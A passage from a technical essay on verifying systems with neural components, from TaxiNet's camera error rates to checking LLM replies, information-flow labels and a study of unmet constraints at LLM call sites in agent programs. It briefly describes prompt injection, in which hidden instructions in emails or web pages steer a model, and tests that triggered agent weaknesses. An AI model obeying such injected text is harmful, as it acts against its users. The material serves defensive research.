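Multiplying 0.339 by 0.107 assumes that the two errors are independent, but both come from the same image. If TaxiNet misjudged the position in every image where it misjudged the heading this way, the probability of both errors would be 0.107 instead of 0.036, and the two-step risk would be nearly 3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple, and note that a table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

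The Markov chain also draws the error at each step independently of the previous one, but glare that spoils one image may well spoil the next. The study assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it. Using separate rates for each state accounts for the plane spending more time in some states than the test images would suggest, but not for a change in the weather or a plane that keeps to one part of a position range.

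The researchers then added a guard that checks each image before the controller uses the network's estimate. The guard looks for conditions on TaxiNet's neurons that accompanied large errors in a separate set of test images. If an image meets one of these conditions, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejected pictures in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%. The two-step risk fell from about 1% to 0.4%.

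The model treats each new picture as an independent draw, so ten rejections in a row have probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the plane almost never aborts. But if the plane has barely moved and the light is the same, the guard will probably reject the second picture for the same reason as the first. If all ten pictures are effectively identical, the chance of an abort at each step is 17.9%.

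The rejection rate also depends on the controller. The guard accepted 94.8% of the images in which the plane was heading left, but only 78.7% of those in which it was heading straight. The overall acceptance rate of 82.1% reflects the mix of headings in the test images, but in operation that mix depends on how the controller steers. The researchers mention that the model could use a separate acceptance rate for each state.

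All these rates are estimates. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final risk, but the calculation did not get beyond four steps in two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the plane was heading left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

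Later work loosens some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each condition, such as bright or dark lighting, and bounds the risk over a sequence of conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues criticise guarantees that depend on a single known distribution, and use ranges of probabilities instead. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) also uses ranges, and proves that its models are conservative with high probability. The density ratio could supply such a range. If r is 2 for images of a plane heading right, the chance that TaxiNet reports "left" for one of them could be as high as 0.214 instead of 0.107.

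### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tests complete simulated runs. Users describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. The program under test controls a simulated vehicle, so the runs include any shift that the program's own actions cause. A contract covers a whole run, so users don't need to add up failure probabilities over the calls.

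Each component of the system has a contract, and each contract needs evidence. This can be a set of simulated runs, a proof in the theorem prover Lean, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies the contract, with confidence c. Two contracts together then hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁ · c₂.

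The probability comes from the union bound, so the failures need not be independent. Multiplying the confidences does assume that a misleading result for one contract does not make a misleading result for the other more likely. This assumption makes little difference, since two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8001% with it and 99.8% without it. The bound from testing also requires independent runs, which Scenic provides by sampling a new scene for each run.

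The main case study is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. To measure the distance, it takes the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The researchers assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera is wrong. A Lean proof covers these runs, 35% of the total, and the tool runs all its tests on the rest. A second study uses a drone that must keep clear of a wall and the ground in wind.

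The table gives the guaranteed probability that a run is safe, after eight hours of simulation.

| Study | Runs that need no simulation | Testing alone | With proofs and assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

No simulated drone run failed under either method. The combined method simulated 1,738 runs, about as many as testing alone, but counted another 1,980 as safe without simulating them. Its bound on the failure probability was therefore about half the bound from testing alone.

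The published counts for the car raise a doubt about the assumptions. When Vin and colleagues tested all conditions, the distance readings met their contract in 93.88% of runs. The combined method gives a lower bound of 95.59% for the same contract, higher than the observed rate. If the readings were always accurate under the sensors' rated conditions, testing alone should have produced about 130 violations, but it produced 220. Either the simulated sensors sometimes miss their assumed accuracy under those conditions, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. The reliability of the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% depends on the assumption about the sensors.

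Vin and colleagues also say that dividing the program into components avoids repeated work, since only the components that change need new tests or proofs. This is true if the other components were verified by proof, because a proof covers every run. But a probability estimated by testing applies only to the distribution of runs used in the tests. If someone replaces the car's controller, the car follows the one in front at different distances and speeds, and the old test result for the distance readings may no longer hold. We would then need new tests or a density ratio between the old runs and the new ones.

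Neither study uses a real perception network. The simulated camera returns the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's sensors also add new errors at each step. Such a model cannot reproduce a network that makes the same mistake every time it sees the same scene. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Running a real network on simulated images would capture its repeated mistakes, but the guarantee would apply on real roads only with a bound on how much more likely any image is on the road than in the simulator.

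## What can be proved when the call is to a large language model?

The networks discussed so far each had one narrow task, such as steering a car. Many programs now call a large language model, a network trained on so much text that it can attempt almost any task described in words. The program builds a request (called a prompt), sends it to the model, and acts on the text of the reply.

Assume-guarantee reasoning fails here because nobody can complete the network's half of the proof. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters, while one version of Llama 3, a language model from 2024, has 70 billion. No network verifier can handle a model that large. Many models also run on their developer's servers, so the person verifying the program does not have the weights.

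A faster verifier would still need a postcondition to check, and no formula defines, for example, a fair summary of an email.

The same prompt can also produce different replies, because a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this random choice. But if the provider replaces the model, the program can still behave differently even though nobody has changed its code.

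### Checking the reply instead of the model

A proof can still havoc the call. As with the tank, this is good enough if the program checks the reply before using it:

```
def checked(i):
    r = model(i)             # havoc: r could be anything
    if check(i, r):
        return r
    return fallback(i)
```

With P again as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, two statements prove the contract for the whole function:

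- **Check:** for every possible reply r, if P(i) holds and check(i, r) succeeds, then Q(i, r) holds.
- **Fallback:** if P(i) holds, then Q(i, fallback(i)) holds.

Neither statement depends on the model, so the proof still holds if the replies are random, if the model changes, or even if an attacker writes the replies. But the input guard in the ACAS designs decides before the call, so it still needs a proof about the network.

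The rule follows from Hoare logic, the standard logic of contracts, which writes the contract of a piece of code C as {P} C {Q}. *FM-Agent* (2026) states the logic's rule for two pieces of code in sequence. If {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q} hold, then so does {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}. Here F₁ is the call and F₂ is the if-statement. A havocked call establishes nothing about r, so R is the same as P, and F₂ must establish all of Q.

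The rule assumes that the call changes nothing in the program except r, and that the program uses exactly the value it checked. If the program checks one parse of the text and later parses the text differently, the proof does not apply. The call also needs a time limit, after which the program uses the fallback.

For example, suppose a program asks a model for the order that sorts a list of numbers. For [30, 10, 20], the right reply is [1, 2, 0] because, counting from 0, entry 1 is the smallest, followed by entries 2 and 0.

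```
def sort_order(a):
    n = len(a)
    p = parse(model(a))      # [] if the reply is not a list of integers
    if (len(p) == n and set(p) == set(range(n))
            and all(a[p[k]] <= a[p[k+1]] for k in range(n-1))):
        return p
    return ordinary_sort_order(a)
```

The postcondition is that p contains every position exactly once and that the numbers never decrease when read in the order p gives. The program tests this completely. If p has n entries and they include all n positions, none can occur twice. If each number is at most the next one, it is also at most every later one.

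A weaker check would not support the proof. If the program tested only that the numbers never decrease, it would accept [1, 1, 1], which turns the list into 10, 10, 10. The order of the tests matters too. If the comparison came first, a reply of [7, 0, 1] would crash the program, because the list has no entry 7.

The sorting example shows that the method is useful when checking an answer takes less work than finding one. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives another contract that a program can test completely. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the result must be in the list, and no entry may exceed it.

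The car's contract is also completely testable. If a language model proposed the steering correction u, the program could test whether |u + 2x − y| < 1.25 and use y − 2x whenever the test failed. The car would stay on the road whatever the model replied, as long as the program finished in time for the next step.

*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes "generate-and-check" as the dominant way to use language models in program verification. A model proposes an invariant, a contract or a proof step, and a conventional verifier accepts or rejects it. In *ConVer* (2026), a model proposes contracts and loop invariants, and the software verifier ESBMC makes every decision about them. *ShannonProver* (2026) uses models to write proofs about cryptography in the theorem prover EasyCrypt. It recompiles each finished file from scratch and rejects it if any step still lacks a proof, so a model's mistake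 wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem unless EasyCrypt itself is wrong.

A tool that searches for proofs has no fallback that always finds one, so its contract must be weaker, guaranteeing only that either Q holds or the program reports failure. The caller must then be safe in both cases.

### When no check can test the truth

Suppose the program asks the model to summarize an email. The program can check that the summary is not empty, has at most 50 words, and mentions no day or name missing from the email. If the email says that the hospital has cancelled Tuesday's operation and kept Thursday's, a summary with the two days swapped passes all these checks.

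A contract for a summary would refer to what the email means, and the program has no formal version of that meaning. Similarly, the car's program doesn't have the true position that the camera's contract refers to.

We can still prove properties of how the program handles the summary, for instance that it never runs the text as code or sends it to anyone but the email's recipient. But these properties hold even if the summary is false.

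The program could ask a second model whether the summary is faithful, but the proof has to havoc that reply too, so it can establish only that the program never shows a summary the second model rejected. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes the same limit explicit. Its framework proves that an output meets a stated specification, given what the models returned, but does not try to prove that the output is true. In one of its checks, models divide an answer into claims and judge which ones contradict the source documents. The check blocks the answer if too many do, and the theorem prover Lean verifies only that calculation.

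In a test with planted contradictions, this check caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. How much such a check catches depends heavily on the specification. In another of Koomullil's tests, Lean-checked conditions on an agent's file operations blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The conditions let the other third through because they did not forbid those actions.

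A program can also retry after a failed check, because a language model may give a different reply the next time. Retrying did little for a camera network that kept receiving the same image. It is harmless if the check is complete, but with a partial check it lets through more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Suppose that half of all replies are right, 10% are wrong but pass the check, and 40% fail it. One attempt returns a wrong answer 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, retrying until a reply passes raises this to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

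*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example of a loop that asks a model to write the factorial function in the researchers' own language and sends back any syntax error until the reply parses. The model took three attempts. But the function printed in the paper expects another function as its first argument, so it does not compute factorials on its own. The parser could not detect this because it checks only syntax.

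### Programming languages for model calls

Another approach builds the check into a programming language, where it is easier to reason about. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language for agents, which are programs in which a model chooses the next action. Each model call takes and returns text, and a construct called `guard` tests a result against any condition that code can decide. Liu proved in Rocq that a well-typed program either returns a value of its declared type or stops at a failed guard. The proof covers only models that run at temperature zero. Nearly every value in the language is text, so the types guarantee little, and guards have to check anything more specific.

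We can prove some useful properties without checking the model's reply. Every loop in Liu's language has a fixed limit, so we can bound the cost of a run in advance. If an agent takes at most 20 steps and makes one call per step at no more than $0.01, a run costs at most $0.20 whatever the model returns.

Sometimes the model's reply is a program. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns code, and accepts the code only if it type-checks against a given set of definitions. This applies the same proof rule, using a type-checker as the check.

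In a loop, an unchecked reply must not affect anything the invariant relies on. *ToolGate* (2026) applies this principle to the tools an agent uses, such as a search engine. Each tool has a contract, and the program adds a result to its trusted state only if the result satisfies the contract's postcondition. If every accepted result preserves the invariant, the induction works as it did for the tank.

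Garby and colleagues prove a different type of property, about which data can influence which actions. This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page and the model follows it. In their language, values can carry labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label. If a prompt contains a stranger's email labelled "untrusted", the model's reply is also untrusted, and the program can refuse to make a payment using an account number from that reply.

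Their main theorem, checked in Lean, is roughly that changing the secret data does not change the probabilities of the public outputs, and that changing the untrusted data does not change those of the trusted outputs. It does not cover what somebody could learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, so every agent written in the language inherits the guarantee. On a banking benchmark, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs that contained one. The guarantee only limits which data can influence an output, so a model can still misread a trustworthy document.

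### What existing programs check

Most programs that call language models are written in ordinary languages, where adding checks is up to the programmer. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular open-source agentic systems, programs that call language models as they run and act on the replies. The systems include coding assistants, web-browsing agents and research tools. Together they have 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, the places where a program builds a prompt, calls a model and uses the reply.

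One reply can contain several outputs, such as a choice of tool and a message for the user. The researchers traced 917 outputs and found that 48% determine what the program does next or are run as code. For 73% of these, no person sees the output before it takes effect.

A call site's contract contains constraints on when the program makes the call, what the prompt contains, and which replies the program accepts. Weng and colleagues give each constraint one of three assurance levels. For example, suppose an agent must never delete files:

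- **Prompt-only:** the prompt tells the model not to delete files, but the program never verifies that it complied. A model error or an injected instruction can break the constraint.
- **Code-checked:** the program inspects each reply and rejects any that would delete a file. Only a bug in the check can break the constraint.
- **Capability-bound:** the program gives the model no way to delete files, so no reply can break the constraint.

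A constraint stated only in the prompt contributes nothing to a proof, because the proof treats the reply as havocked, meaning it can take any value, including one that violates the constraint. A constraint checked in code provides the check that the proof rule requires. A constraint enforced by limiting capabilities needs no check, because every possible reply is safe in that respect.

Reading a program shows which constraints it enforces but not which ones it lacks. The researchers therefore reconstructed an expected contract and an implemented contract separately, using four language-model agents that each saw only part of the material:

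1. One agent read the call site and described what the call must achieve, without describing how the code does it.
2. Another agent saw only this description and derived the expected contract. It included a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that the constraint would prevent, and only if the constraint would not reject legitimate replies.
3. A third agent saw the code but not the expected contract, and listed the constraints that the program enforces.
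4. The last agent compared the two contracts.

The separation matters because an analyst who reads the code first may overlook the same things as the programmer.

Three of the researchers then reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. Two reviewed each item independently, and the third settled their disagreements. They checked all the expected contracts, without seeing the code, but only a sample of the implemented constraints.

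Agreement between reviewers was at least 0.91 out of 1 on the measure the researchers chose. On Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, it was only 0.33 for whether the descriptions were free of implementation details. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low when reviewers approve nearly everything. Excluding the 48 descriptions flagged as not neutral changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The expected contracts still depend on judgments about what each program needs, and other analysts might have included somewhat different constraints.

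By this standard, 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints are unmet. Programs check 39% of all expected constraints only for some values or on some paths through the code, and omit another 15% entirely. The failure rate is highest for constraints on the reply, at 72%, even though 97% of the reply constraints that programs implement are checked in code.

At 82% of the call sites, code checks something both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with an assessed contract (5.3%) satisfy all of it. This test is strict, because sites have more than five expected constraints on average and fail if they miss one. Still, the median site satisfies only a third of its contract, and sites whose outputs reach control flow or execution do hardly better than the others.

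The programs often check the form of a reply but not its content. For instance, a program may confirm that the reply names a tool without checking that the tool is one it offered the model. Another common failure is to treat an empty or unreadable reply as permission to continue. In terms of the proof rule, the check may be correct, but the fallback violates the postcondition.

The researchers found 1,697 unmet constraints and judged 83% of them unlikely to cause a security problem, for instance because a later check stops the bad value or because the only effect is a failed run or a worse answer. A proof that the program works correctly might still need some of those constraints. In 114 of the remaining cases, enforcing the constraint would block or narrow a path to harm. These cases come from 60 distinct weaknesses, of which the researchers triggered 38.

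They triggered 36 of the 38 through a real model's replies, sometimes without any attacker. The other two needed no model call. The tests used one model and up to ten versions of each attack, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. For 15 of the 22 weaknesses that never triggered, the model or its provider's safety system refused to produce the harmful value, though a different model might not refuse.

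Code fixes stopped the original failure in all 38 cases. Each fix was the smallest patch that enforced the missing constraint, and the patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. In three cases a modified version of the bad input still got through, and Weng and colleagues count only 23 weaknesses as completely closed. Closing some of the others requires a judgment about meaning that a simple check cannot make. The fixes were tested on particular inputs, whereas the proof rule requires a check that excludes every bad reply.

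### Guarantees for queries over many records

Some programs ask a model the same question about thousands of records. For example, a law firm might want to find every contract about data privacy in an archive. A strong model is expensive, so the program may use a cheaper one for most of the archive. Code cannot check the answers, but statistical methods can limit how much accuracy is lost by using the cheaper model.

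*Semantic Operators* (2024) introduces operations that filter, join, rank, group or summarise records according to instructions in ordinary language, along with LOTUS, a system that runs them. It defines the correct result of each operation by a "gold algorithm". For a filter, the gold algorithm runs a strong model on each record separately. A faster method is acceptable if it comes close enough to this result with a stated probability.

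The fast filter works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of records and run both the cheap and the strong model on it.
2. Use the sample to choose an upper and a lower threshold for the cheap model's score, which estimates how likely a record is to match.
3. Keep the records that score above the upper threshold, drop those below the lower one, and send the rest to the strong model.

The user sets targets for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the records the filter keeps that the strong model would also have kept, and recall is the share of the records the strong model would have kept that the filter also keeps. Each target gets half of the permitted failure probability, so by the union bound the chance of missing at least one target is no more than the permitted probability. In a fact-checking test with both targets set to 0.9 and a permitted failure probability of 0.2, the faster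 program ran 1.7 times as fast as the original and reached 99.8% of its accuracy.

With the car's camera, it was difficult to match the test distribution to the one in use. These queries avoid that difficulty because the sample comes from the archive they will process. Records added to the archive later require a new sample.

But LOTUS chooses its thresholds using the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples and is only approximate for small ones. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested SUPG, an earlier method that relies on the same theorem. In some cases, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure probability was 10%.

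Their own method, BARGAIN, uses statistical bounds that hold for samples of any size. For a classification task, they define accuracy as the share of the n records on which the program's answer matches the strong model's, and guarantee that

P(accuracy ≥ T) ≥ 1 − δ

for a target T. Their δ is the chance that the whole query misses its target, so it corresponds to one minus the confidence in the terms used so far, while 1 − T limits the share of individual answers that may differ.

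BARGAIN starts with a high threshold, above which the program uses the cheap model's answer. It samples records that score above the threshold until it can decide whether the target is met. It then tries lower thresholds in turn and stops when one appears to miss the target. This concentrates the sample on records that affect the decision. On eight datasets, BARGAIN reduced calls to the strong model by up to 86% more than SUPG did.

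Zeighami and colleagues also prove that when few records match, no method can both guarantee the recall target and achieve high precision. They therefore let users choose a weaker guarantee in such cases.

Both guarantees concern whether the program agrees with the stronger model, not whether its answers are correct. Suppose the strong model is wrong about 10% of the records and the program agrees with it on 90%. The program could be right about anywhere from 80% of the records, if every disagreement is a new error, to all of them, if every disagreement corrects one of the strong model's mistakes. To bound the program's actual error rate, people would have to label a random sample of its answers and apply the usual sampling bounds.

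For a query with several operations, *Semantic Operators* proposes dividing the permitted failure probability and the accuracy target among the operations. The union bound justifies dividing the failure probability, but meeting each operation's accuracy target does not guarantee that the query meets its own. Suppose the strong model would find 1,000 contracts about data privacy, of which 110 fall under French law. A first filter for privacy finds 900 of the 1,000, but the 100 it misses are all French, perhaps because the cheap model is less accurate on French text. A second filter for French law then finds 9 of the 10 French contracts that remain. Both filters have a recall of 90%, yet the query returns only 9 of the 110 correct contracts.
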